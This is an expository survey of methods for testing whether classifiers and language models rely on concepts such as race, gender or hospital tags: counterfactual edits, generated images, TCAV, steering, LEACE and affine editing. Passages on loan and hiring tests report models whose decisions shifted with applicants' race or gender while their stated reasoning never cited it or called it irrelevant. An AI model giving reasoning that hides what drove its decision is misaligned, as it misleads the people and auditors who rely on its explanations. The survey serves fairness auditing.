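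The side changes are a more serious problem. In the published example for tone, the casual version of a loan application asks for money to "take a nice vacation", while the formal version mentions a holiday for "my family and me", so the model may have responded to the mention of family. In the Spanish example, the edit added both the language and experience translating documents, which is an extra qualification. Arcuschin and colleagues acknowledge that some flawed pairs may pass the check, and treat a detected concept as a candidate for further audit.

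The rule about citations can also hide a model's reliance on a concept, because a model that dismisses a concept as "not a factor" counts as having cited it. If the model writes that an applicant's heritage is irrelevant but its decision still changes with that heritage, its reasoning is misleading, yet the program drops the case. This particularly affects Grok 4.1 Fast, which often comments on demographic details. The program reported no bias for Grok in university admissions, but it had dropped 87% of the concepts before testing them, so Grok may well have relied on some of the dropped concepts.

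The program can miss biases in other ways. In five runs on the loan task with Gemma 3 12B, it found a gender effect every time but an effect of minority ethnicity only twice. Arcuschin and colleagues also planted biases by instructing Gemma 3 27B to favour certain applicants and hide the reason. The program detected 85% of these and got the direction right each time. It therefore finds strong biases reliably, but a single run that finds no bias does not show that a model is unbiased.

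### Generating pairs of images

An image has no words to swap, so Goyal and colleagues trained a conditional variational autoencoder to produce the pairs. Its encoder compresses a picture into a short code, and its decoder turns a code back into a picture. Both also receive the class and the value of the concept, such as "shower" and "dog present", so the code only needs to store everything else.

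Such a network can produce pairs in two ways. The tester can decode a random code twice, once with the concept and once without, to generate both images. Or the tester can encode a real photograph, decode the resulting code with the concept switched, and compare the output with the photograph.

Goyal and colleagues tested both methods on pictures they could edit exactly, so they knew the true causal effect. They used coloured bars, coloured digits, and photographs of bathrooms and showers with an object pasted in. The percentages in the table show how strongly the concept was associated with the class in the training data.

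| Pictures | True effect | Two generated images | Real and generated image | Difference without intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bars: 99% of horizontal and 1% of vertical bars red | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| Bars: 99% of horizontal and 50% of vertical bars red | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.04 | 0.69 |
| Digits: strongest link between colour and digit | 0.094 | 0.097 | 0.099 | 0.154 |
| Object in 99% of bathrooms and 1% of showers | 0.694 | 0.651 | 0.345 | 0.841 |

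Comparing two generated images gave estimates close to the true effect in all four cases. Comparing a real image with a generated one came close for the digits, but it missed at least half of the effect for the pasted object and nearly all of it for one set of bars. This may be because passing an image through the network changes more than the concept, so the difference in output includes the classifier's response to blur or other changes. A tester could check this by also decoding the real image with its original concept value.

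No exact edit exists for real faces. Goyal and colleagues trained a classifier to tell men from women using pictures in which 99% of the women and 1% of the men were blonde. The estimated effect of blonde hair was 0.585 when they compared two generated images and 0.513 when they compared a real image with a generated one. With a different image generator, StarGAN, the estimate was 0.523. This agreement is reassuring, but StarGAN's edits might share some of the same errors.

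A generator also learns from data in which concepts are correlated. If most training pictures with bicycles also contain cars, a request for a bicycle may produce a car as well. Goyal and colleagues suggest two checks that can expose a bad generator. Changing the class itself should have a large effect (for the digits, it was 0.152 out of a possible 0.2), and changing a meaningless label should have almost none (0.003). They warn that a generator can pass both checks and still give a wrong estimate.

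### Adding a disease to a chest X-ray

Newer image generators can edit detailed medical images from a written instruction. *RoentMod* (Cooke, Jung and colleagues, 2026) used one to test models that read chest X-rays. These models usually check for several diseases at once, and sick patients often have more than one. A model could therefore learn to raise its score for pneumonia whenever it detects any disease.

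RoentMod is a diffusion model, which creates images by removing noise step by step. It adds some noise to a real X-ray, then removes it guided by a prompt such as "right upper lobe mass". The noise only partly covers the original, so most of the patient's anatomy stays in the image. Cooke and colleagues built RoentMod from two existing models without further training.

Cooke and colleagues used an image-editing model to add each of eight findings to 100 X-rays that showed no disease. Two radiology readers examined the 800 resulting images and found 93% of them realistic. Six findings appeared in 89% to 99% of the images that should have contained them. Emphysema and lung nodules appeared in only 76% and 70%, so the researchers left them out of the later tests.

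They then compared four diagnostic models' scores on the original and edited X-rays. To put the models on a common scale, they converted each score to a percentile, its rank among the model's scores for all patients. All four models raised their scores for diseases that RoentMod had not been asked to add. For example, adding a lung mass raised the Ark+ model's scores for all the other findings by 20 to 58 percentile points.

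Some of these increases may be correct, such as a higher score for an enlarged heart. The readers saw an enlarged heart in 92% of the images with added edema (fluid in the lungs) and in 35% to 50% of the images for the other findings. Cooke and colleagues removed images with unintended diseases outside their list of eight, but an enlarged heart is on the list. A higher score for hernia is harder to justify, because hernia has little to do with edema.

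The test also compares real images with generated ones, so a model might respond to traces left by the generator. Cooke and colleagues warn that the edits may include changes too subtle for human readers to notice, but heat maps for one of the models show that it focused on the added disease. A better check would be to have RoentMod process the X-ray with a prompt for a healthy chest, as a placebo control.

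Cooke and colleagues also trained a new model on a mixture of real and edited images. On new images from the same source as the real ones, its AUC for edema was 0.90, compared with 0.77 for a model trained on real images from that source. On images from a Spanish hospital, the difference was smaller, 0.80 compared with 0.76. The new model responded much less to unrelated diseases, but it tended to underestimate a second disease when one was already present, because each edited training image had one added disease.

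### Strengthening a property step by step

Comparing a picture with and without a property can miss an effect that rises and then falls. *Towards Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property Gradients* (Penzel and Denzler, 2025) gives the example of a model that estimates age from a photograph. As a young person's brown hair turns grey, the model may predict a higher age. Once the hair is completely white, the prediction may fall again, because some young people dye their hair platinum blonde. A test that compared only brown hair with white hair would find no effect.

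Penzel and Denzler therefore create a series of edits. They use a diffusion model that follows instructions such as "change the fur color to black". At each step, it predicts the noise to remove both with and without the instruction, then combines the predictions:

guided prediction = prediction without instruction + s × (prediction with instruction − prediction without instruction)

Raising the number s makes the edit follow the instruction more closely. The tester runs the classifier F on each image in the series and calculates the average size of the change in its output:

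score = average over the series of |slope of F|

If the outputs for brown, grey and white hair were 0.1, 0.6 and 0.1, the difference between the first and last outputs would be zero, but the average change between neighbouring images would be 0.5. With only two images, the score is the absolute difference between their outputs. The score depends on how evenly the series is spaced, and equal steps in s may not produce equal steps in greyness.

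As a first test, Penzel and Denzler trained three networks to tell cats from dogs. One was trained on a normal mixture, one on only dark cats and light dogs, and one on the reverse. They then gradually darkened the fur in a picture of a dog. Both biased networks changed their prediction along the way, while the normal one kept predicting "dog". The scores for fur colour were similar, at 0.0109 and 0.0110 for the biased networks and 0.0099 for the normal one, so on this picture the change in prediction separated the networks far better than the score did. The supplement to a later version, *Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property Gradients*, reports average scores over light-furred cats. The gap is clearer there, with 0.0025 and 0.0041 for the biased networks and 0.0010 for the normal one.

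Reliance can also vary during training. Penzel and Denzler trained networks to classify faces as young or old and tested them after every round of training by greying the hair in one photograph. One network's response to hair colour rose and fell from round to round, although it always classified the original photograph correctly. A test of an early version may therefore not apply to the version people use.

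The series can also be made without an image generator. In some collections of skin photographs, harmless moles often appear next to coloured patches. Penzel and Denzler blended such patches into pictures of melanoma. A network trained on data with this correlation scored 0.0053, compared with 0.0006 for one trained without patches, and on average it changed its answer to "healthy". They also photographed toy animals rotating on a turntable. CLIP matched the pictures to the right animal best when the toy stood sideways. Real photographs like these cannot contain a generator's mistakes, but few concepts can be varied with a turntable.

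Generated edits sometimes fail, such as the attempts to change a background shown in the supplement. But a person can look at an edited picture and reject it, which is much harder with an edit to a network's activations. Input edits can also test a property that the network has never learned to represent.

### Concepts that cannot be changed alone

An edit can follow the instruction perfectly and still produce an inconsistent question. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) points out that this can happen when one concept is changed but correlated concepts are left alone. For example, if a tester changes a patient's age from 70 to 7 but leaves the retirement and grandchildren in the notes, a model may respond to the contradiction. If the tester removes those details too, the result measures more than the effect of age.

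A smaller change may avoid the problem. Changing a patient's age from 70 to 68 requires no other changes to the notes, though it tests only a small part of the effect of age. For gender, a tester can choose conditions that affect both men and women. Some concepts, such as pregnancy, imply many other facts about a patient. A tester can study the effect of a pregnancy on a decision, but not the effect of the word "pregnant" with every related fact unchanged.

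## Measuring sensitivity along a concept direction

Some concepts are hard to edit in an input but easy to illustrate. An eye clinic may have hundreds of retina photographs with laser scars, but no reliable way to add such scars to another photograph. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) proposed testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV) for such cases. The tester uses examples to find a concept direction inside the network, then calculates whether a tiny step in that direction would raise a class's score.

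### From examples to a score

1. Collect inputs that show the concept, and a second set of random inputs. For some concepts, Kim and colleagues used only 30 pictures from a search engine.
2. Run both sets through the network and record the activations in one layer.
3. Train a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations. Its boundary is a flat surface in activation space. The vector at right angles to this surface, pointing to the concept's side, is the concept activation vector v, scaled to length 1.
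4. For each input x of the class under study, calculate how fast the class score changes along v.
5. Report the share of these inputs for which the score rises.

Let a(x) be the layer's activation for input x, and let h be the function by which the later layers turn an activation into the logit of the class. The sensitivity in step 4 is a derivative:

S(x) = lim(ε→0) [h(a(x) + εv) − h(a(x))] / ε = ∇h(a(x)) · v

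The gradient ∇h lists how fast the logit changes with each neuron. The result of step 5 is

TCAV score = (number of class inputs with S(x) > 0) / (number of class inputs)

Suppose a layer has two neurons and the vector for "male" is v = (0.6, 0.8). The table shows four made-up photographs of doctors.

| Photograph | Gradient of the "doctor" logit | Sensitivity S |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 2) | 0.6×1 + 0.8×2 = 2.2 |
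| 2 | (2, −1) | 0.4 |
| 3 | (−3, 1) | −1.0 |
| 4 | (−1, 0.8) | 0.04 |

Three of the four sensitivities are positive, so the TCAV score is 0.75. Photograph 4 counts as much as photograph 1, although its sensitivity is 55 times smaller.

Any two sets of pictures produce a vector, even two random sets, so a tester has to rule out chance. Kim and colleagues retrain the vector, typically 500 times, with new random pictures each time, and use a t-test to check whether the average TCAV score differs from 0.5. Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Explainability*, compare scores with chance more directly. They also train vectors to separate one random set from another, and accept a concept only if its average score differs from the average for these random vectors.

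Both tests reuse the same concept pictures in every run, so a significant result doesn't show that other pictures of the concept would give a similar score. The review *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) warns that TCAV is highly sensitive to the quality, number and diversity of the examples. A simple check is to sort other pictures by how well their activations match the vector. When Kim and colleagues sorted pictures of stripes by a vector for "CEO", the top three were pinstripes, so the vector may have partly represented suits.

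### What a derivative leaves out

The derivative describes an intervention in which the tester adds a tiny multiple of v to the activation, changes nothing else, and works out how the later layers respond. A larger change can have an effect that the derivative doesn't capture. Suppose a network's pneumonia score is the strength of a hospital tag in its activations, capped at 1. For an X-ray with a tag of strength 3, the score is 1 and strengthening the tag slightly doesn't change it, so the derivative is zero. But deleting the tag would lower the score to 0. If every pneumonia X-ray has a tag this strong, TCAV will not detect that the network relies on the tag, even though it relies on nothing else.

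The TCAV score can also overstate a concept's influence, because it counts the signs of the directional derivatives and ignores their sizes. If a concept slightly raises a class's logit on every input, its score is 1.0 even if no realistic change in the concept would flip a decision. This may explain Goyal and colleagues' result with coloured bars, where colour had the maximum TCAV score but no causal effect. Nicolson and colleagues point out that when only linear steps follow a layer, the gradient is the same for every input, so each concept vector scores exactly 0 or 1. To learn what a larger change in the concept does, the tester has to make that change, for example by steering.

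### Captions and retinas

Kim and colleagues applied TCAV to two widely used image classifiers. Some results were expected, such as the importance of stripes for "zebra", but others suggested bias, such as the importance of "female" for "apron". Because nobody knew what these networks relied on, the researchers also built a test case in which they could find out.

Kim and colleagues trained four networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a word written on each picture. In one training set the word always named the object, and in the others a random word replaced the correct one in some share of the pictures. A network could learn to classify by the object, the caption, or both. To find out which, the researchers tested the networks on pictures without captions. For cabs, accuracy stayed high for all four networks, and the TCAV score was higher for the picture than for the caption.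 For cucumbers, both accuracy and the TCAV score for the picture were higher in networks trained with less reliable captions.

The agreement covers only two classes, but heat maps did much worse. Fifty people looked at heat maps for two of the networks and rated the importance of the picture and of the caption. Their ratings put the two in the right order only 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

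In the medical case, a network graded diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that threatens sight, from 0 (none) to 4. For level 4, TCAV scores were high for the findings that doctors use and low for an irrelevant one. For level 1, they were also fairly high for a type of aneurysm more typical of level 2, and the network often graded level 1 cases as level 2. The scores pointed to a more specific problem than an accuracy figure would have, and the doctor the researchers consulted said she would like to tell the model to give this finding less weight at level 1.

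However, the TCAV score doesn't fully explain the grading error. It indicates that more of this finding would raise the level 1 score, but the network would move cases up to level 2 only if the finding raised the level 2 score even more. The TCAV score can't show this because it depends on how many derivatives are positive, not on how large they are.

### Vectors that point the wrong way

In *Navigating Neural Space*, Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) object that TCAV uses the vector that best separates two sets of activations, which may differ from the direction in which the concept changes them.

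Suppose a concept adds 1 to neuron A and nothing to neuron B, while the picture's brightness adds the same amount to both. Neuron A alone is an unreliable sign of the concept because brightness raises it too. Subtracting B from A cancels the brightness, so the best separator is (1, −1), which is (0.71, −0.71) when scaled to length 1. The concept moves activations along (1, 0). If the gradient of the class score is (1, 2) in every picture, the derivative is 1 along the concept's true direction but 0.71 − 1.42 = −0.71 along the separator. The TCAV score would then be 0, even though the concept raises the class score in every picture.

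Pahde and colleagues' remedy is a pattern-based vector. A separator predicts the concept label t from the activation a. A pattern-based vector instead describes how the activation changes with the label:

v = cov(a, t) / var(t)

For a concept that is either present or absent, the concept direction is the difference between the average activations with and without the concept. Fuentes and Mueller used the same method for expertise. In the example, the direction is (1, 0) if both sets of pictures are equally bright on average.

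Pahde and colleagues tested the vectors by making pairs of pictures, one with a concept and one without, and measuring how the activations changed. Pattern-based vectors matched this change better than separators did in all 13 convolutional layers of a VGG-16 network, on three datasets. Separators were better at detecting whether a concept was present, which is what they are trained to do.

A second test used computer-generated birds. Each of the ten classes had one defining part, such as the wing or the beak, and the other parts varied at random, so an accurate network had to use the defining part. In VGG-16 and EfficientNet, pattern-based vectors gave TCAV scores as far from 0.5 as possible, while separators gave less extreme scores. In ResNet18, both kinds of vector reached the maximum. This test is weaker evidence than the first because it measures only the distance from 0.5, so a vector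 pointing in exactly the opposite direction would score equally well.

### Correlated concepts and disagreeing layers

Confounding also affects a difference between average activations. If the men in the example pictures wear white coats more often than the people in the random ones, the vector for "male" partly represents white coats.

Nicolson and colleagues trained a network on drawings of coloured shapes in which only triangles could be red. Red had a high TCAV score for the class "striped triangles", although only stripes and shape define that class. The researchers attribute this to overlap between the vectors for "red" and "triangle". They think the network probably doesn't use red, because it classified all 2,374 test images with striped triangles correctly. But every red shape in these drawings was a triangle, so a network could use colour as evidence without making a mistake. Testing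 the network on a drawing of a striped red square would show whether it uses red.

Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026) provide clearer evidence in *ICON decomposition*. They trained a skin-cancer classifier on pictures without one artefact, the outline of a microscope lens, then audited it on sets of pictures in which they had added the outline to a growing share of the melanomas. Although the classifier stayed the same, the importance that a linear probe assigned to the outline rose with the outline's correlation with melanoma, up to 12% of the total for all listed concepts and classes. Scores from separators and from pattern-based vectors stayed high and fluctuated. A network can react to an object it has never seen, but that would hardly explain why the probe's result followed the correlation in the audit pictures.

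Rane and colleagues' own method, ICON, divides the variance of a layer's activations among all the listed concepts and the outcome, and assigns any shared part to the strongest contributor. In the last two layers of the clean classifier, ICON attributed less than 1% of the variance to the lens. In classifiers trained on melanomas with the lens, the lens's share at the output rose to as much as 43%. But ICON only analyses activations without changing them, and its rule for shared variance could hide a weak shortcut that is correlated with a stronger concept.

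TCAV scores can also depend on the layer. In Nicolson and colleagues' drawings, the concept "cross" appeared to raise the score for "solid red squares" in one layer and lower it in the next. They tested many concepts and classes, and in 23% of cases for the drawings and 14% for an ImageNet classifier, at least a quarter of the layers showed the opposite effect from the rest. They suspect that vectors from different layers capture different aspects of a concept, so they recommend testing several layers. *E-TCAV* (2026), which approximates the scores faster, also treats disagreement between layers as a weakness of TCAV.

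Careful checking may leave the tester without an answer. Nicolson and colleagues examined a melanoma classifier using medical concepts such as irregular blood vessels. With random pictures for comparison, the separators were only 50% to 65% accurate. Using pictures that lacked the concept raised accuracy to between 60% and 75%, but then the vectors for regular and irregular vessels were more similar to each other than to those for other concepts. The researchers concluded that neither set of vectors could give meaningful scores. For rulers, a possible shortcut, the influence on the answer "malignant" appeared positive at one layer and negative at another.

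### Scores that change between runs

The vector depends on a random sample, so the score does too. *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (Wenkmann and Garreau, 2026) proves that, under mild conditions, the variance of the vector shrinks in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of random examples. But in most of its experiments, the variance of the TCAV score leveled off as N increased.

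Photograph 4 in the first table shows why. If a new sample changes v from (0.6, 0.8) to (0.64, 0.77), that photograph's sensitivity changes from 0.04 to −0.02, and the TCAV score drops from 0.75 to 0.5. If a sensitivity is truly zero, the sign of its estimate is random no matter how precisely the tester estimates v. Wenkmann and Garreau therefore advise testers to divide their random examples among several runs and average the scores.

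Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026), in *α-TCAV*, replace the yes-or-no count with a gradual one:

smoothed score = average over class inputs of Φ(κ S(x) / τ(x))

Here τ(x) is the standard deviation of S(x) across samples of the vector. The function Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 at zero. The tester chooses κ, and a very large κ restores the original count. If κ = 1, each term is the probability that the true sensitivity is positive, assuming normally distributed errors and no prior preference for any value. If τ is 0.2 for all four photographs, the terms are 1.00, 0.98, 0.00 and 0.58, and their average is 0.64. With the changed vector, the average falls only to 0.61.

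Schnoor and colleagues also show that setting κ = 1/√(s − 1) gives the same expected score as averaging s separate runs, with no greater variance in their model. They therefore advise testers to compute one vector from all the examples. This is compatible with Wenkmann and Garreau's advice to divide the examples, which helps a tester who keeps the yes-or-no count.

Smoothing makes the score more reproducible, but the score still doesn't measure effect size. With enough examples, τ becomes so small that even a sensitivity of 0.04 counts as almost 1. Smoothing doesn't remove confounding either. In Schnoor and colleagues' tests on bird photographs, a vector for an attribute could partly reflect the species that tend to have it. Comparing birds within each species gave a different vector and, in some cases, considerably different scores.

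### Signals that nobody thought to test

All these repairs assume that the tester has named the right concept. In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) ask what happens when the tester has not. They imagine an engineer who receives a network that uses a hospital tag to detect arthritis in knee X-rays, and who has no reason to suspect the tag.

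They trained networks on three tasks: estimating age group from hand X-rays, grading arthritis in knee X-rays, and recognising dog breeds. In some training sets, they added a signal (a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background) to the pictures of one class. To check whether a network relied on the signal, they took pictures without it that the network had assigned to other classes, added the signal, and measured the flip rate from this input edit, which is the share of pictures the network then assigned to the signal's class. They classed a network as "spurious" if the rate exceeded 85%, and as "normal" if it stayed below 10% for every signal and class.

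They then compared three kinds of explanation. Heat maps usually highlighted a visible signal in the spurious networks, but often did so in normal networks too. The second method, which ranks training pictures by their influence on a prediction, could point to the signal only if the tester started from a picture that contained it.

In the TCAV tests on the hand X-rays, a radiologist marked six regions that doctors examine to judge bone age, such as the wrist and certain finger joints. Adebayo and colleagues computed TCAV scores for these regions and for the added signals. TCAV detected reliance on the tag and the stripes when they tested for those signals directly, and it raised no false alarms for normal networks. It did not detect reliance on the blur, even when they tested for it.

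They next compared only the scores for the six regions, as a tester who didn't know about the signal would have to do. A statistical test found no difference between spurious and normal networks. Such a test can miss small differences, but the result is plausible because TCAV computes each concept's score separately. The score for the wrist doesn't have to change when the network also uses a tag.

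Adebayo and colleagues asked 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before, to rate whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The researchers warned only some participants about possible spurious signals. The table gives the median ratings.

| Explanation shown | Spurious network, no warning | Spurious network, warning | Normal network, no warning | Normal network, warning |
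|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat maps (SmoothGrad) | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| TCAV | 3 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |

Only participants who received both a warning and TCAV scores rejected the spurious network. Warned participants also rated the normal network lower when they saw TCAV scores or no explanation, so general suspicion may explain part of the effect.

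A tester who suspects that a network relies on a hospital tag doesn't need TCAV. They can paste the tag onto X-rays, as Adebayo and colleagues did to establish which networks relied on it. TCAV is more useful for concepts that are hard to add to a picture, such as retinal aneurysms. A tester with no specific suspicion needs to find candidate concepts first, and automatic searches can miss some. Adebayo and colleagues expect that a search that groups image segments would find a tag but not a blur.

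ICON at least measures the share of a layer's variance that no listed concept explains, and a large share can mean that the list is incomplete. But Rane and colleagues note that it can also mean that the network encodes a listed concept in a way that a linear method cannot capture. Even if a concept is missing from the list, it may be a genuine sign of disease.

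## Adding, removing or neutralising a concept direction

TCAV calculates the effect of a tiny step along a concept direction. A tester who can change a model's activations while it runs can instead take a full-sized step, run the later layers, and check whether the decision changes.

### Three operations

As before, the direction is the difference between two group averages, here scaled to length 1. If μ₁ is the average activation for one group's files and μ₀ the average for the other's, then

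u = (μ₁ − μ₀) / |μ₁ − μ₀|

and an activation h has position p = h · u along this direction. Three operations change this position and leave the rest of the activation alone:

- Steering, h + αu, adds a chosen amount α to the position.
- Projection to zero, h − pu, sets the position to 0. It is a simple form of ablation, which means removing a feature's contribution to the activations.
- Affine editing, h − (p − m)u, sets the position to a neutral value m, here the midpoint between the two groups' average positions.

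Suppose a loan model's activations have an average position of 3 for one group and 1 for the other, so m = 2. The model approves an applicant at position p if 1.2 − 0.4p is positive. An applicant from the first group has position 3.4.

| Operation | Position | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.4 | −0.16 | Reject |
| Steering with α = −2 | 1.4 | 0.64 | Approve |
| Affine editing | 2 | 0.4 | Approve |
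| Projection to zero | 0 | 1.2 | Approve |

Projection to zero gives the applicant a score of 1.2, while the two group averages give scores of 0 and 0.8, so zero is not a neutral value here. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) uses a scale on which the group averages lie at +1 and −1 and their midpoint at 0. On that scale, projection to zero moves the applicant to −2, well beyond the second group's average of −1.

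Steering with α = −2 shifts the applicant by the difference between the groups. *Representation Surgery* (Singh and colleagues, 2024) proves that this shift is the smallest affine edit, in the least-squares sense, that gives one group the other's average. The shift also preserves the 0.4 by which this applicant exceeds the group average, which affine editing discards because it moves everyone to 2.

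A flipped decision shows that the model uses the direction, but not that it uses group membership, because the decision would also flip for a member of the second group who happened to be at 3.4. The tester therefore needs counterfactual pairs, made by switching the applicant's group in the file. If the switch moves the position from 3.4 to 1.4, the two versions score −0.16 and 0.64. Affine editing gives both versions a score of 0.4, and projection to zero gives both 1.2. Either operation removes the difference between the scores and makes the model approve everyone, but only affine editing gives a score between those of the two group averages.

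### Removal by repeated projection

A network may encode a concept along several directions, so removing one could leave others for the later layers to use. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar and colleagues therefore removed directions repeatedly, training a linear classifier to predict a property of each word from BERT's activations, projecting out the directions it used, and training a new classifier on what remained. They stopped when a classifier did hardly better than always guessing the most common answer. Then they measured how often BERT's final step still predicted the right word. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

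| Property | Directions removed | Probe accuracy (most common answer) | Word accuracy before | After removal | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, such as noun or verb | 264 | 92.3% (31.8%) | 94.1% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of name, such as person or place | 133 | 93.5% (86.1%) | 94.0% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1% (59.3%) | 94.0% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
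| Grammatical relation | 738 | 76.0% (11.4%) | 94.1% | 7.1% | 12.3% |

Removing part-of-speech information did far more harm than removing random directions, which is good evidence that BERT's final step relies on that information. In a version of the test that hid the word from BERT, accuracy fell from 78% to 4% for conjunctions but only from 43% to 34% for nouns. BERT replaced words such as "and" and "of" with "rotate" and "say".

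Where a phrase starts was easy to read from the activations, but removing this information did no harm. Elazar and colleagues suggest that earlier layers may already have used it. The result for grammatical relations is hard to interpret, because removing them took out 738 of the 768 dimensions in BERT's activations, and removing almost any 738 ruins the model. When the researchers restored each removed property and retrained the model's last step, accuracy recovered fully or almost fully for the other properties but only to 73.8% for grammatical relations. The projection had therefore destroyed other information too.

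### Exact linear erasure

Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, found a way to remove much less. They proved that linear predictors can do no better than a constant guess exactly when all groups have the same average activation. (This holds for any convex measure of error.) For a concept with two values, removing a single direction is enough. Among all affine edits that equalise the averages, LEACE is the one that changes the activations least:

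r(h) = h − W⁺PW(h − μ)

Here μ is the overall average of the activations. The matrix W rescales them so that they vary equally in all directions, P picks out the part that correlates with the concept, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling.

Suppose two groups differ on average only in neuron A, while neurons A and B tend to rise and fall together within each group. Setting A to its average would discard this shared variation. LEACE preserves the shared variation by replacing A with the best linear guess from B. *MidSteer* (Gaintseva, Stepanov et al., 2026) proves that projection to zero is the same as LEACE if the activations average zero and vary equally and independently in all directions. The loan model's activations do not average zero, which is why projection to zero gave such an extreme score.

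Belrose and colleagues repeated the part-of-speech test on BERT with 18 word classes. Twenty rounds of repeated projection removed 360 dimensions and still left traces that a classifier could detect, while LEACE removed 17 dimensions and left none. Repeated projection did the most harm at layer 6 and LEACE at layer 11, so the layer where the information appears to matter most depends on the method. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) also found that repeated projection makes random changes to the activations, and that LEACE and a single projection along the difference of averages are more precise.

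Because LEACE does so little damage, Belrose and colleagues could use it to erase part-of-speech information at every layer of a language model. In LLaMA 7B, an early open model from Meta, this raised the prediction error from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while erasing random directions left it at 0.69. An older erasure method raised it to 3.24. All the models they tested clearly rely on part of speech, but a tester using only the older method would have overestimated how much.

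They also erased gender from BERT's activations for short biographies, which a classifier used to predict each person's profession. The gap between men and women in how often the classifier predicted their profession correctly fell from 0.198 to 0.084, while overall accuracy fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. When they refitted the classifier to the erased activations, the gap rose to 0.158.

Groups with equal averages can still differ in ways that a later layer could use. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that a linear score can still rank one group above the other. Suppose three out of four members of one group are at position 1 and the fourth is at −3, while everyone in the other group is at 0. Both averages are 0, but a random member of the first group ranks above a random member of the second 75% of the time. A later layer that responds only to positions above 0.5 would treat the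 groups differently.

### Removal by further training

In *CausaLM*, Feder and colleagues removed concepts by training BERT further. They combined several objectives into one loss, the quantity that training reduces:

loss = language loss + control loss − λ × concept loss

The language loss keeps BERT good at its original task. The control loss preserves a related concept, such as race. The minus sign makes training increase the error of a classifier that predicts the target concept, such as gender, and λ sets the weight of this term. The researchers then trained one emotion classifier on the original BERT and another on the altered BERT, and measured how much their predicted probabilities differed.

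They checked this estimate on template sentences such as "Sara feels excited as she walks to the gym", where they could find the true effect by swapping the name and pronouns. Gender or race was unrelated to the emotion in some training sets and correlated with it at about 0.24 in others.

| Concept | Link with emotion in training | True effect of a swap | CausaLM | Repeated projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
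| Gender | None | 0.086 | 0.125 | 0.313 |
| Gender | 0.24 | 0.210 | 0.241 | 0.437 |
| Race | None | 0.014 | 0.046 | 0.591 |
| Race | 0.24 | 0.345 | 0.332 | 0.650 |

A tester using repeated projection would have concluded that a classifier relied heavily on race when it hardly used race at all. Feder and colleagues suggest this happened because the method does not protect the control concepts.

CausaLM came much closer, but it compares two separately trained classifiers, so its estimate includes the effects of anything else the extra training changed. Removing a concept also differs from swapping it. In the loan example, a swap changes the score by 0.8, while affine editing of an applicant at a group average changes it by 0.4. In Abraham and colleagues' tests on restaurant reviews, CausaLM did slightly worse than their simple baseline.

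### Neutralising race and gender in hiring

*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) applied affine editing to hiring decisions. Karvonen and Marks took 120 real résumés from information technology, dropped nine very long ones, and gave each a name and pronouns that signalled a Black or white man or woman. The models answered "Yes" or "No" to whether the applicant should get an interview. Every prompt included one of four instructions against bias, and the main results are averages over the four.

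With this simple prompt, the four open models Karvonen and Marks tested had average race gaps of no more than about 2 percentage points. They then made the prompt more realistic by adding a company's name, the job's location and text from Meta's careers page about its culture. The gap in Mistral Small 24B rose to more than 11 points. Three commercial models (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash) showed gaps of 6 to 9 points. Across all settings, the gaps in interview rates reached 12%.

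The race gaps shrank when the commercial models wrote out their reasoning first, but widened again when the models were instructed to accept only the top 10% of candidates. The reasoning did not reveal the bias. Claude Sonnet 4 changed its decision on 63 résumés when the applicant's race or gender changed, but never cited either in its reasoning.

The substantial gaps all favoured Black over white applicants and women over men, as in Arcuschin and colleagues' tests. They remained about as large when Karvonen and Marks deleted the passages praising diversity from Meta's text, which suggests that those passages were not the main cause. In *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability*, Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026) found the same pattern using made-up applicants for 177 occupations. On average, models trained to follow instructions selected women 13% more often than otherwise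 identical men, Black applicants 8% more often than white ones, and disabled applicants 6% less often than non-disabled ones. The researchers also compared ten such models with their versions before this training, and found that it had increased the advantages for women and Black applicants about fivefold.

Karvonen and Marks could edit only the open models, because they had no access to the activations of the commercial ones. They computed the directions from a separate set of short decision scenarios written by a language model, so the edit had to work on real résumés that had played no part in its design. At each layer, they subtracted one group's average activation from the other's, divided each neuron's difference by that neuron's standard deviation, and scaled the result to length 1. Then they edited the activations at every layer and every position in the text:

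h′ = h − (p_race − m_race) u_race − (p_gender − m_gender) u_gender

The table shows the results with Meta's context. A positive gap favours Black applicants. The exam is MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

| Model | Race gap before (points) | Race gap after (points) | Exam score before | Exam score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 11.6 | −0.6 | 79.9% | 79.8% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 10.3 | 0.2 | 73.2% | 69.5% |
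| Gemma-3 27B | 3.8 | 0.5 | 77.3% | 76.2% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 2.1 | −0.5 | 75.7% | 75.2% |

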